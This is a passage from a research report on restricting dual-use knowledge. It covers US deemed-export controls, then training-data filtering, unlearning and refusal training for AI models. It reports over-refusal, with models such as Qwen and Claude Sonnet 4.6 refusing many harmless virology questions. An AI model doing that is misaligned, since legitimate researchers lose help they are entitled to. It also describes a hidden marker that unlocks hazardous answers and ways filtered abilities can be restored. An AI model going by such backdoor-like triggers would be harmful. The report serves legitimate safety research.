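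Other evidence makes strong deterrence less likely. In 2003, 85% of applications were for nationals of countries that the inspector general considered a concern. If employers had been avoiding difficult cases, most applications would have been for people from friendly countries. Between 2000 and 2003, officials approved 78 of 107 applications for Iranians and Iraqis, despite a general policy of refusing exports to both countries.

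The rule also could not deter people who did not know about it. The committee found that many universities and companies seemed unaware of it or had found ways to work outside it. Two of the Commerce Department's own scientific agencies did not realise that sharing know-how about controlled equipment could need a licence during fundamental research. The licence conditions may have done some good, but the department was not checking whether anyone followed them.

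This evidence fits a mixture of waste and ignorance better than deterrence. It does not show that the rule was useless, because nobody could count the employees who would have taken something home without it. The harm is just as hard to measure. The refusal figures leave out foreign scientists whom companies never hired because of the paperwork, and projects that suffered because their best researchers could not see all the data.

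The committee also cited a breakdown of foreign attempts to collect technology from American defence contractors. Requests for information made up 34% of the methods, purchases of controlled technology 32%, and the use of foreign employees 1%. That suggests deemed exports are a minor route, although an unsolicited email is much easier to notice than an employee remembering what they learned at work. Most of the export violations the committee knew of involved American citizens, who are exempt from the deemed-export rule.

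### High walls around small fields

The committee proposed to protect fewer things better, with "high walls" around "small fields". Outside experts would review the Commerce list every year, and anyone who wanted to add or keep an item would have to justify it. That would reverse the incentive that had kept the pathogen list growing.

Companies and universities with a good record could become "trusted entities". They would train their staff, report violations and accept yearly audits. In return they could share most technology internally without separate licences. Everyone's applications would go through the same seven questions:

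1. Do the person's loyalties lie with a country of concern? If so, refuse.
2. Is the information classified? If so, refuse.
3. Is its military use truly significant? If so, refuse.
4. Is it readily available outside the United States? If so, no licence is necessary.
5. Is the work fundamental research? If so, no licence is necessary.
6. Is the organisation a trusted entity? If so, it can decide for itself.
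7. Would sharing the information do more harm than good? Officials decide case by case.

If officials took the questions literally and in order, they would refuse militarily significant technology at the third, before asking whether a foreign supplier already offers it, even though the committee's main complaint was that the existing rule ignored foreign supply. They would also refuse it before considering the research exemption, so the government could restrict unclassified fundamental research, which NSDD-189 rules out. The panel partly intended to allow such restrictions. In *Deemed export controls expected to be eased* (2008), Augustine told Physics Today that the panel wanted to leave the government an "opening" other than classification, but that officials would have to justify each use of it.

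A university official asked why the loyalty check came before anyone had established that the technology was controlled. Augustine conceded that there was no good reason to do the check first. Doing so would have meant investigating people who wanted to learn about uncontrolled items, such as toothbrushes.

Twelve business groups raised a more basic objection in a February 2008 letter to the Commerce Secretary, quoted in the National Foreign Trade Council's *NFTC and CEE Critical of Advisory Committee Report on Deemed Exports* (2008). They agreed that the list was too long but complained that the committee had given no criteria for shortening it, so they expected agencies to leave it much as it was. The committee also wanted officials to consider a person's birthplace, past residence and activities as well as citizenship. The groups compared this to processing top-secret clearances for thousands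 of people, and predicted that applications would rise from under a thousand a year to many thousands.

These groups wanted fewer controls, and their members had presumably contributed to those 600 pages. But they were right that the committee's proposals depended on each other. Closer scrutiny of people is practical only if the list is short. If the government had adopted the scrutiny without shortening the list, the rule would have become much more burdensome.

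The committee seems to have foreseen that the government might not adopt its new process. In that case, it advised keeping the "and" in the definition of "use", because people understood it and it allowed university research to continue. The two-person gap would remain, but the committee evidently thought research mattered more than closing it.

### What auditors feared, and what changed

In February 2008, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Commerce Department Announces Steps to Implement Deemed Export Advisory Committee Recommendations* (2008) said that the Commerce Department had begun discussing the committee's proposals with other departments. The committee had worried mainly that the rule covered too much. Three years later, *Export Controls* (2011), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that too many people were getting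 around it.

Between 2004 and 2009, the government approved about 1.05 million work visas in engineering, computing and the sciences for people from 13 countries of concern. It licensed deemed exports to 3,178 people from the same countries, equal to about 0.3% of the number of visas. GAO acknowledged that not every visa holder needs a licence, since a programmer at a bank, for example, may never see anything on the control list. These figures therefore don't show how many people needed a licence but didn't have one.

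There was firmer evidence that some were. Over the same period, the Commerce Department fined 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million for giving foreign nationals unauthorised access to controlled technology. The department also screened far fewer overseas visa applications, down from about 54,000 in 2001 to 150 in 2009. Officials said that following up leads and intelligence produced better investigations, but they gave GAO no documents to support this. They had a point about efficiency, since the 54,000 checks had produced only about 160 cases for even limited follow-up.

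The rule was also producing unnecessary applications. On the department's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 licences connected with "use" technology. The department spent 17 months processing them before it told the institutes that they no longer needed to apply, although the definition had not changed. If the officials in charge of the rule could not apply it consistently, a small biotechnology company would probably struggle to do so.

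Much of the old rule survives. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) still assigns people to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, and it does not include the seven questions or the trusted entities. The definition of fundamental research now depends on whether the researchers have accepted restrictions, which is close to what the committee suggested, but it keeps the phrase about results that scientists "ordinarily" publish, which the committee had called circular. One rule for companies abroad considers more than citizenship, and in some cases lets them share American technology with employees from third countries if they screen those employees for substantive contacts with countries under arms restrictions.

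The definition of "use" also still joins its six functions with "and". The laboratory guidance states that a foreign researcher who only operates a controlled fermenter needs no licence, because operation alone is not "use". Working in a high-containment laboratory or having access to a dangerous pathogen does not by itself require one either. But the wider definition of "technology", reproduced in *Technology Definitions* from the Defense Department's export control office (DTSA), now names the six functions separately and joins them with "or". That seems to let officials control a single function, such as repair, in the list entry for a particularly sensitive item without controlling it for every machine on the list.

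Enforcement has also become more selective. More than two million foreign students and scholars were at American universities in 2019. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) found that the Commerce Department was choosing which universities to warn about illegal transfers without analysing which faced the greatest risk. In response, the department used three risk factors to pick 20 universities and assigned an agent to each. Since 2024 it has reviewed those factors every year, much as the committee wanted outside experts to review the control list.

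## Leaving topics out of the training data

Export controls restrict who may receive knowledge. AI developers can go further and filter a subject out of a model's training data, so the model never learns it. Unlike deemed-export and catch-all rules, this restriction cannot depend on who is asking or why.

Training a large model is expensive, so there is little evidence on how much protection a wider filter adds. A few groups have now tested this in the most direct way, by training the same model several times with different material left out.

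### A keyword list, then a classifier

O'Brien and colleagues did this for *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted to remove the knowledge behind WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of facts related to biological weapons. They had 24,453 papers on those subjects from the test's creators. A language model read about 15,000 of them and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary writing. The team then dropped terms that were too common in general biology papers, leaving 6,178.

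The filter first searches each document for these terms. Documents with fewer than two of them go straight into the training data, so a simple text search clears more than 90% of the material. The rest go to a classifier, which scores each passage from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to contain the target knowledge. This step is meant to keep harmless documents that share vocabulary with dangerous ones. The team set a very cautious threshold, removing any document with a passage that scored above 0.0105. This removed about 5% of the documents in the final stage of training, compared with about 2% at a threshold of 0.5.

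The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns. Each model trained on the same amount of text, in a main stage that drew on about 410 million web documents and a shorter final stage with more scientific papers. The team trained one model on unfiltered data. For the strong filter, the team removed every document the keyword list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the final stage. The weak filter was the same in the main stage, but in the final stage the team used the classifier to keep some of the flagged documents and removed only 4.96%.

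| Filter | WMDP-Bio, multiple choice | WMDP-Bio, options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |

The multiple-choice column leaves out 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. In the next column, the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them. Random guessing would score 25% in the first three columns.

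Both filters removed about half of the model's above-chance score on the multiple-choice questions, and nearly all of it when the options were hidden. The strong filter was not clearly better than the weak one. With 868 multiple-choice questions, each score has a margin of error of about three points, so the differences between the filters could easily be due to chance.

This is a limited test of filter width, because the two models differed only in the final stage, which supplied about a tenth of the text. But the team also trained a model that used the classifier in both stages, and it scored 35.3% and 25.7%. Removing the extra documents that only the keyword list caught seems to have added very little protection.

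The filters did not visibly damage general ability. The weak filter appears to have improved it, but most of that gain came from a single reading test, and the team trained each version only once. The effect on ordinary biology is less clear. The team measured it separately with school and college questions, but its finding of no apparent loss applied to abilities outside biology.

### Harmless documents and the knowledge they carried

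The keyword list caught 98% of the target documents in a labelled test set, but 56% of the documents it flagged there were harmless. This high share is unsurprising because the list includes terms that appear throughout medical research, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". The share of harmless documents among those flagged in the real training data is unknown, because labelling enough of the data would have been too much work.

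Random samples of the removed documents show that even the weak filter took out a paper on Crohn's disease, a report on rejection of lung transplants, a news story about oil prices during the Covid pandemic, and the Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that organisers cancelled because of the pandemic.

Losing the basketball article does almost no harm, since a model can learn about basketball from thousands of others. The same is true of most of the harmless documents, which is probably why the general scores held up. The harm is greater in subjects where the filter removes nearly everything, because the model has few other documents to learn from. One of the sampled papers was about liver disease caused by hepatitis B. A filter that removes most papers like it could leave a model of little use to a liver specialist, and a general knowledge test has too few questions on the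 subject to show this.

O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well filtered models use a document in the prompt, with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The models answered well when given the abstract, except for those the team had also edited after training. A developer that keeps its model on its own servers could make use of this ability to learn from the prompt by filtering widely and then connecting the model to a library of the missing papers for users it trusts.

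### Different widths in models of biology

Some AI models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of text. Developers can more easily choose which sequences to leave out of the training data because databases record which organism each one came from, but different developers have still made different choices.

Evo 2, a model of genomes, was trained without viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), though its training data included viruses that infect bacteria. ESM3-open, a model of proteins, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues report in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) that both models did worse on viruses as a result. ESM3-open did only slightly worse on other proteins. Neither case shows whether a narrower exclusion would have worked as well.

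An October 2026 study tested this directly. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained versions of ESM-2, an earlier protein model, on about 50 million sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and the model learns by predicting ones that the researchers have hidden. They removed nested sets of proteins, so that each wider set contained all the narrower ones. These are the results for the model with 650 million parameters:

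| Proteins removed | Entries removed | Share of all entries | Rise in loss on viral proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| From virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% | 0.102 nats |
| From all viruses | 434,907 | 0.88% | 0.125 nats |
| From all viruses, plus close non-viral relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.8% | 0.161 nats |

Loss measures how badly a model predicts. If the model gives the correct amino acid a probability *p*, its loss is −ln *p*, measured in *nats*. When the average loss rises by *x* nats, the typical probability of the correct amino acid is multiplied by e^(−*x*). A rise of 0.102 nats therefore means the model typically gave the correct amino acid about 10% less probability than before, and a rise of 0.161 nats means about 15% less.

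Excluding 42 times as many entries made the effect only about 1.6 times as large, so by these figures a narrow exclusion achieves most of what a wide one does. The loss on non-viral proteins changed by less than 0.01 nats, so the wide exclusion did almost no harm there.

Other results from the study weaken the case for a narrow exclusion. More than half of the extra effect came from removing the non-viral relatives, proteins from a related topic that had been helping the model predict viral ones. This leakage increased with model size. Removing the relatives as well as the viruses added 0.012 nats at 150 million parameters, 0.036 at 650 million and 0.086 at 3 billion. The team trained each version only once, but the trend suggests that a narrow exclusion that is sufficient for a small model may leak more in a large one.

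The width of the exclusion also mattered much more on another task, predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds. For models with 650 million parameters, the narrowest exclusion lowered accuracy on viral proteins by 0.4 percentage points and the widest by 3.6.

### Where the losses fell

The effect varied widely between viruses, which the average over all viral proteins doesn't show. Excluding every virus from the training data raised the loss by 0.361 nats for viruses that infect humans but are not on the security lists the team used, which include the US select-agent list. The loss rose by 0.070 nats for pathogens on those lists, and by only 0.008 for influenza A. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, make up much of the unlisted group.

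The likely reason is that a filter can only remove an ability the model would otherwise have had, and the unfiltered models were much better at retroviruses than at any other virus family. For the listed pathogens, going from the narrowest exclusion to the widest added just 0.015 nats. In these models, no choice of width did much to reduce ability with the viruses that worry governments most. A filter would have more ability to remove in models that are better at those viruses.

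The effect was mostly limited to the excluded families. When the team removed only viruses that infect humans, or only those that infect eukaryotes, the model generally did as well as before on the remaining families. The largest exceptions were families with few test sequences, for which the estimates are unreliable. These results favor narrow exclusions, because a model trained without human viruses is still useful to people who study plant viruses, and it learns little about human viruses from the plant ones.

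Further training on permitted data partly restored one lost ability, ranking mutations by how they affect what a protein does. The rankings were scored on how well they matched laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. On viral proteins, the 3-billion-parameter model with the widest exclusion scored 0.141. After further training on laboratory measurements from non-viral proteins only, it scored 0.214. That closed 63% of the original gap to the unfiltered model, although the figure was 33% on a second set of measurements. The unfiltered model also improved with the same training and stayed ahead.

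The model had presumably learned something general about how mutations affect proteins, which it could apply to viruses. Excluding more viral sequences would not block this general-skill route. A developer would have to withhold measurements on proteins unrelated to viruses.

### The cost to virologists

The tiny change on non-viral proteins shows how little the exclusion affects people who study something else. It does not measure the effect on virologists, who lose the model's performance on viral proteins. The study counts the rise of 0.161 nats on viral proteins as a success, but that rise also means the model is a worse tool for someone designing a vaccine.

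The uneven losses make this worse, because HIV researchers would probably bear much of them while the protection against listed pathogens would be slight. Maiwald and colleagues point out that their tests measure ability on viral proteins, not the ability to cause harm, so their results cannot show how much leaving out the data would improve safety. Anyone with access to the withheld sequences can restore the lost performance for less than $80 of computing time in the largest model, which limits both the harm to virologists and the protection.

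Similar results from language models need the same care. If researchers remove a subject and report that everything else still works, they have measured how much the removal hurts people who work on other subjects, but most of the people who wanted the model's help may work on the removed one.

### Removing words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even if only one paragraph is about the restricted topic. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI found that their GPT-2 model had learned some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. To remove that French with a document filter, they would have had to discard a good deal of English text.

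In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filter single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Their models are too small to have dangerous abilities, so the researchers use medicine as a stand-in for the core topic and biology as the related topic to keep. A classifier uses the words on both sides of each token to judge whether it is medical, since "virus" may refer to an infection or to a computer program. The researchers then either hide the medical tokens completely or let the model read them without learning to predict them.

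One study compared token and document filters at many settings, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, the token filter reduced biology ability less. It could also suppress medical ability further. With medical tokens hidden, the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With a document filter, the figure was about one-thirtieth.

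The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. They also did slightly worse on biology, the nearest related topic, but not measurably worse on other subjects. The boundary between medicine and related topics was again a matter of judgement. Rathi and Radford counted virology as part of medicine, the subject to be removed, although other researchers use the same virology questions to measure knowledge that a restriction should leave intact.

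A model trained without a subject may still answer questions about it, but badly. One filtered model answered a question about dry lips with a fluent explanation that they could be a symptom of cancer or heart disease. A developer would want such a model to decline medical questions. Rathi and Radford found that models trained with medical tokens hidden learned to do this about twice as reliably as an unfiltered model, while still answering ordinary questions. The model trained with a document filter learned it poorly and refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

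They suspect that the token-filtered models were just learning to tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In another test, the filtered models had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease, both of which the filter had removed. This is a disadvantage of wide filters, because a model trained without any virology may learn to refuse virology questions in general but struggle to refuse only the dangerous ones.

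Rathi and Radford call filtering "a blunt instrument" even at this level of detail. Their classifier removes words that are about medicine, which are not always the words that teach a model medical skills. More aggressive filtering removes more of the topic, but it also lowers the model's performance in all areas.

### Topics that a developer can switch off

All of these filters set the same boundary for every user. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a way to train one model on everything but store selected topics in parts that the developer can remove. The method builds on *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced a way to direct what a model learns from particular data into chosen parts of the model.

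One method adds a small module for each restricted topic to every layer of the model. When the model trains on a virology paper, the virology module is active and always learns from it, while the shared part of the model learns from only some of these papers. When the model trains on ordinary text, the shared part always learns, and a random module is occasionally active too, so that the model learns to work with or without the modules. After training, the developer can switch off the virology module, which removes most of what the model learned only from virology papers.

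Roland and colleagues first tried this on children's stories about 48 themes. They scored each model by how much of an ordinary model's training was needed to match its performance. With the module for one theme, "a deadline or time limit", switched off, the model did as well on that theme as an ordinary model 61% of the way through training. A model that had never trained on the theme scored 65%. Both scores are well above zero, presumably because stories about deadlines use much the same language as other stories. Themes whose modules stayed on averaged 95%.

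They then used real data on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for private code. Again, switching off a module worked about as well as filtering out the topic. This held for models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and the method took one training run instead of the five needed to train separately filtered models. When only some of the data had topic labels, the method removed topics far better than filtering did.

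The virology module holds whatever the model learned from virology papers, dangerous or not, so switching it off restricts the whole subject. But a developer could leave it on for a hospital virologist and off for the public, so the broad restriction matters less to honest users who can prove who they are. Narrower modules may also be possible. When the researchers used 20 story themes instead of four, the model still kept them separate, although slightly more of each theme remained after they switched it off.

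### Levels for new data

In February 2026, Bloomfield and colleagues proposed restricting data even earlier, at the laboratories that produce it. Their proposal has five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), and access would be stricter at each level.

| Level | What it covers | Access |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | All other biological data, which is the vast majority | Open |
| BDL-1 | Genetic sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed, with records of use |
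| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as the range of hosts, for virus families that could cause pandemics in animals | Users with a confirmed identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on traits such as transmissibility and immune evasion, for families likely to infect humans | Approved uses only |
| BDL-4 | Data on variants with enhanced traits of this kind, for families likely to cause human pandemics | Users who pass screening in advance |

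BDL-1 starts where Evo 2's exclusion does. The higher levels depend on both the virus and what the data show about it. A bare genetic sequence stays at BDL-1, while measurements of how mutations change the virus's behaviour go higher. At the top two levels, researchers would send their code to a secure facility that holds the data and get back only results that someone had checked.

The proposal covers only newly created data, so the millions of sequences already in public databases would stay open. That keeps the burden on science small, but the levels would do little to limit what a model can learn from existing records. An independent board would write the rules, and researchers would have guaranteed deadlines and a right of appeal. Those provisions address the delays that made up much of the burden of export licensing.

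The levels rest on the assumption that a model's abilities closely follow the kind of data it learned from. Maiwald and colleagues' results partly support this, because excluding a virus family mainly affected the model's ability on that family. But the non-viral measurements that restored some of their model's ability on viruses would be BDL-0, open to everyone. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that several models already predict from sequences alone how well viruses will thrive, without the measurements that the higher levels protect. They say the levels will need revision if models become better at generalising in this way.

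They would lift the restrictions for any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak, because doctors and vaccine makers then need data quickly. Officials could restore the restrictions once the outbreak ended, but by then anyone could have copied the data or trained a model on them.

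## Unlearning and refusal training: how restrictions spread inside a model

A developer who changes what a data filter covers has to train the model again. Unlearning and refusal training take less compute because they adjust an existing model. But both change weights that the model also uses for other topics, so a change aimed at weapons questions can also affect its answers about ordinary virology.

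### Why unlearning damages nearby knowledge

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer turns every word into a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, and passes it to the next layer. Texts with similar words and meanings tend to have similar hidden states.

Li and colleagues built their 2024 unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), on these hidden states. It scrambles the hidden states for hazardous text while holding those for ordinary text in place. To do this, it adjusts the weights to make the following sum as small as possible:

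‖h(hazardous) − c·u‖² + α‖h(ordinary) − h₀(ordinary)‖²

Here *h* is a hidden state in the changed model and *h₀* is the same hidden state in the original. The direction *u* is random but fixed, *c* makes the target unusually large, and *α* sets how much the ordinary text counts. Later layers process the oversized hidden states poorly, so the model can no longer answer.

On Zephyr-7B, a small open model, RMU reduced accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing scores 25%. Accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, and accuracy on college biology stayed about the same. But accuracy on virology and introductory computer security dropped sharply, and Li and colleagues concluded that RMU "unlearns too much".

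One remedy is to include ordinary biology in the text whose hidden states RMU holds in place. The team had collected such text but used Wikipedia articles instead, because RMU worked better when the protected text was unlike the hazardous text. When the two were similar, the model could relearn the hazardous knowledge. The team didn't try to unlearn chemistry, because it was unsure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability.

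Even the good general score is partly misleading, because most questions in a general test are far from the removed topic. In *RA²*, Ling, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked models which pigment makes plants green. A model treated with RMU answered "chlorophyll", but it produced gibberish when the same question followed a short safety preface containing terms such as "biosecurity". In a larger test, the researchers put a WMDP question before each general knowledge question. The original Zephyr model still answered 55.9% of the general questions correctly, but the RMU version answered only 29.5%, close to guessing. A hospital safety officer could easily write a prompt that mixes topics like this.

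These results suggest that unlearning spreads because hazardous and ordinary topics share hidden states. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) tested this directly in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*. They trained six small models on the same Wikipedia articles, but varied the share of training, from none to all, during which biology articles could change only a few weights reserved for biology. Models with a larger share had hidden states for biology that were more separate from those for other subjects.

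The researchers then removed biology from each model with three unlearning methods and compared the models at the same amount of forgetting. With RMU and one other method, the most separated models lost only about a quarter as much on other subjects as the least separated one. With the third method they lost about three-quarters as much, a difference that may be due to chance. Performance fell more in medicine, chemistry and earth science, the subjects closest to biology, than in distant ones. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the special training may have changed more than the separation. But the articles and unlearning methods were the same for all six models, so the results are good evidence that shared hidden states cause some of the damage.

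### Why refusals spread

In refusal training, a developer trains the model on hazardous questions paired with refusals. The model often learns to refuse based on the wrong features of those questions. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) attributes much of the problem to harmless wording in the training questions. The model learns to associate this wording with refusal, and then refuses other questions that contain it.

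Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, illustrate the problem with the questions "How do I shoot someone?" and "Where can I shoot a good photo?" They found that stock refusal phrases in the training data make models rely more on surface cues, such as the shared word "shoot". Models trained only on the reasons for refusing wrongly refused fewer questions and were about as safe.

*BioRefusalAudit* (2026) examined an internal feature linked to refusal in one small model and found it active on 82 of 100 harmless biology questions, even though the model answered them. The feature may therefore respond to biology in general rather than to danger.

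Models in public use show a similar pattern. *BioTIER* tested 52 of them on 398 dangerous questions that they should refuse and 144 harmless ones that they should answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous questions, the highest share of any model, but answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, the lowest share. The harmless questions it refused were mostly on topics close to the boundary between harmless and dangerous. Most of the other models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but many of them also answered most of the dangerous ones.

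These results combine refusal training with developers' outside filters, so they can't show how much of the problem comes from the training. Between May and July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from refusing 45.5% of dangerous questions to refusing 73.5%, while its answers to harmless ones barely changed. But over the same period its refusals shifted almost entirely to a filter outside the model, so better refusal training probably doesn't explain the improvement.

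To isolate the effect of the training, Lee and colleagues trained the open model Qwen2.5-14B to refuse hazardous biology questions, then gave it the 166 ordinary questions in MMLU-Virology. It refused 97 of them. Its refusals followed the overlap the team measured between the hidden states of ordinary and hazardous questions, in which 43% of the ordinary questions fell inside the region that holds 90% of the hazardous ones. When an ordinary question and a hazardous one had hidden states equally far towards the hazardous end, the model was equally likely to refuse either.

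The training data included about 7,000 harmless examples, but these were general conversations, common-sense questions and school science. None of them taught the model to keep answering questions about ordinary virology.

### Teaching the answer along with the refusal

Lee and colleagues propose Token Inoculation, a method that teaches the model the hazardous answers as well as the refusals. It adapts an earlier technique in which developers explicitly ask for a bad behaviour during training, so that the model learns to show it only when asked.

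1. The team continues the model's training on 5,000 biology papers and 10,000 Wikipedia documents, with a special marker before each sentence in the biology papers that scores as hazardous.
2. It then fine-tunes the model on 2,000 hazardous questions, with the marker placed just before each correct answer. It also includes 500 of the same questions without the marker, paired with refusals.
3. When the public uses the model, the developer's system never supplies the marker, so the model refuses.

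Trained this way, the model refused 33 of the 166 virology questions instead of 97. Even among the questions closest to the hazardous ones, it refused only about a third. Lee and colleagues think this is because the model has to work out what answer a question calls for before it can learn to give that answer, and can then base its refusal on the answer instead of the question's wording.

The team also applied the method to computer security, with similar results, but had to add nearly 3,000 harmless security questions to the training data to keep the model from refusing too much. This supports the earlier argument that dangerous and defensive knowledge are harder to separate in computer security than in biology. It also suggests a simpler remedy for biology, adding ordinary virology questions to plain refusal training. The team did not test how much of the improvement this alone would achieve.

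### A score for safety and utility

Lee and colleagues combine a restriction's two aims, safety and utility, in one score. Safety (*S*) is the share of the original model's accuracy on hazardous questions that a method removes, and utility (*U*) is the share of the model's accuracy on ordinary virology that the method keeps. The score is their harmonic mean, 2*SU*/(*S* + *U*), which stays close to the lower value, so a method must do well on both to score well.

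In one test, the models had to write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. The original model answered 42.7% of the hazardous questions and 34.3% of the virology questions correctly. Token Inoculation reduced these figures to 5.3% and 29.5%:

- Safety = 1 − 5.3/42.7 = 0.876
- Utility = 29.5/34.3 = 0.860
- Score = 2 × 0.876 × 0.860 / (0.876 + 0.860) = 0.868

Plain refusal training left 2.0% and 21.7%, which gives a safety of about 0.95, a utility of 0.63 and a score of 0.76. The last column below shows how many responses to hazardous questions were classified by at least one of three AI judges as containing procedures, quantities or other details that could help someone make a biological hazard.

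| Method | Safety | Utility | Score | Virology questions refused | Hazardous responses with usable detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | – | 0% | 45.0% |
| Token Inoculation | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 30.1% | 6.9% |
| Plain refusal training | 0.95 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 48.2% | 3.5% |
| RMU | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0% | 13.8% |

The score gives safety and utility equal weight, which is hard to justify for a catastrophic risk. After plain refusal training, the model gave fewer than half as many correct hazardous answers as it did after Token Inoculation, and about half as many responses with usable detail. If safety has weight *w*, the weighted score is 1/(*w*/*S* + (1 − *w*)/*U*), where *S* and *U* are the safety and utility scores. On these figures, plain refusal training scores higher than Token Inoculation once *w* is above about 0.82, or roughly four and a half times the weight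 of utility. A developer worried about a pandemic could reasonably choose a weight that high.

The weighting also affected which versions the team compared, because it tried several settings for each method and kept the one with the highest score. A heavier weight on safety might have led it to keep different settings. If utility has any weight, a model that gets no virology questions right scores zero, so the score cannot represent the view that a subject is too dangerous for a model to discuss.

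Utility probably also understates what honest users lose. With Token Inoculation, the model refused 50 of the 166 virology questions, but its correct answers fell only from 57 to 49. The original model got most of the questions wrong, so most refusals did not lower the score. The same refusals would lower it much more in a model that knew virology well.

The scoring also treats wrong answers and refusals the same, although an honest user who gets a refusal at least knows to look elsewhere and one who gets a wrong answer may not. RMU scored about as well as plain refusal training, but it refused almost nothing and got 91% of the hazardous questions wrong. Some of those wrong answers still contained usable detail. RMU also got about 75% of the virology questions wrong, compared with 66% for the original model.

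The evidence that Token Inoculation is better than plain refusal training is moderately strong. In the test with written answers, the model trained with Token Inoculation got 49 virology answers correct, against 36 for the model given plain refusal training, but each method had only one training run. The multiple-choice results are more reliable because they average three runs on each of five models. Token Inoculation scored highest on all five, though on Phi-4 its lead over plain refusal training was well within the variation between runs.

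### Setting the breadth with a threshold

In Token Inoculation, the developer directly sets how broad the restriction is by choosing which sentences to mark. Lee and colleagues gave each sentence a hazard score based on two groups of keywords, one from laboratory engineering (including "plasmid" and "CRISPR") and one from clinical medicine (including "patient" and "mortality"). A sentence scores higher the more it resembles the engineering keywords rather than the clinical ones, and every sentence that scores above a threshold *t* gets the marker.

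The team trained models at several thresholds. At *t* = 0.25, it marked 25% of the sentences in the biology papers, and at *t* = −0.10 it marked 86%, which covered biology broadly. On multiple-choice questions, the safety–utility score was highest at *t* = 0.15, where the team marked 40.5% of the sentences and the score was 0.831, compared with 0.701 when no sentences were marked. The model answered more of the hazardous questions correctly when the team marked fewer sentences than this, and fewer of the virology questions correctly when it marked more.

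The best threshold depended on the rest of the training. When fine-tuning used multiple-choice questions, all of them had a hazard score of at least 0.15, and the best threshold was also 0.15. When the team switched to written answers, nearly all the fine-tuning questions scored at least 0.05, and the best threshold fell to 0.05, which marked 64.5% of sentences. The experiment therefore shows that the two stages of training should cover the same material, but it can't show where dangerous biology begins.

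The keywords are also a poor guide to danger, since "plasmid" and "CRISPR" appear throughout ordinary laboratory research. The paper reproduces a document about inherited immune disorders and the Epstein–Barr virus, which causes glandular fever. At the best multiple-choice threshold, 7 of its 18 sentences were marked, including one that a doctor might well need, about which immune cells control the infection. Lee and colleagues call the hazard score a heuristic with room for improvement, and they can't yet change the breadth without marking the text again and retraining the model.

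### Whether models refuse better when they know more

Lee and colleagues also conclude that models refuse more precisely when they know more of the hazardous material. They measure precision as one minus the ratio of the refusal rate on virology questions to the refusal rate on hazardous ones. The score is 0 if a model refuses both equally often and 1 if it refuses only hazardous questions. In the test with written answers, the score works out to 0.66 for Token Inoculation and 0.49 for plain refusal training.

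To test the idea, the team varied the share of correct answers to hazardous questions in the fine-tuning data from 30% to 100% and kept everything else the same. Models that could answer more hazardous questions when given the marker also refused more precisely. The correlation was 0.54 across 24 training runs, and 0.68 across 15 runs with longer written answers.

This relationship is moderate and has another possible explanation. The models with less hazardous knowledge had trained on many false answers, which is different from never having learned the subject. The false answers may have confused them about which questions were hazardous. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could refuse medicine as a whole but struggled to tell medical subjects apart. This suggests a more limited version of the claim, that knowledge of the subject may matter mainly for the fine distinctions a narrow boundary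 requires.

The main objection to Token Inoculation is that it leaves the dangerous knowledge in the weights. With the marker supplied, the model answered 80.4% of the hazardous multiple-choice questions correctly, slightly more than the 79.2% before this training. Lee and colleagues assume that the developer keeps the weights private and controls the marker. Under that assumption the method held up well, and users who typed the marker themselves got more refusals. A developer could also supply the marker for vetted virologists. But the method is unsuitable for an open model, a case the paper excludes, because anyone with the weights could supply the marker.

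Unlearning may not fully avoid this problem. Li and colleagues found that, after unlearning with RMU, a simple statistical test could recover almost none of the targeted knowledge from the model's hidden states. But RMU changes only three layers, and they acknowledged that it may obscure knowledge more than remove it. A developer who wants the knowledge to be absent has a stronger case for filtering it out of the data before training.

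### More precise unlearning

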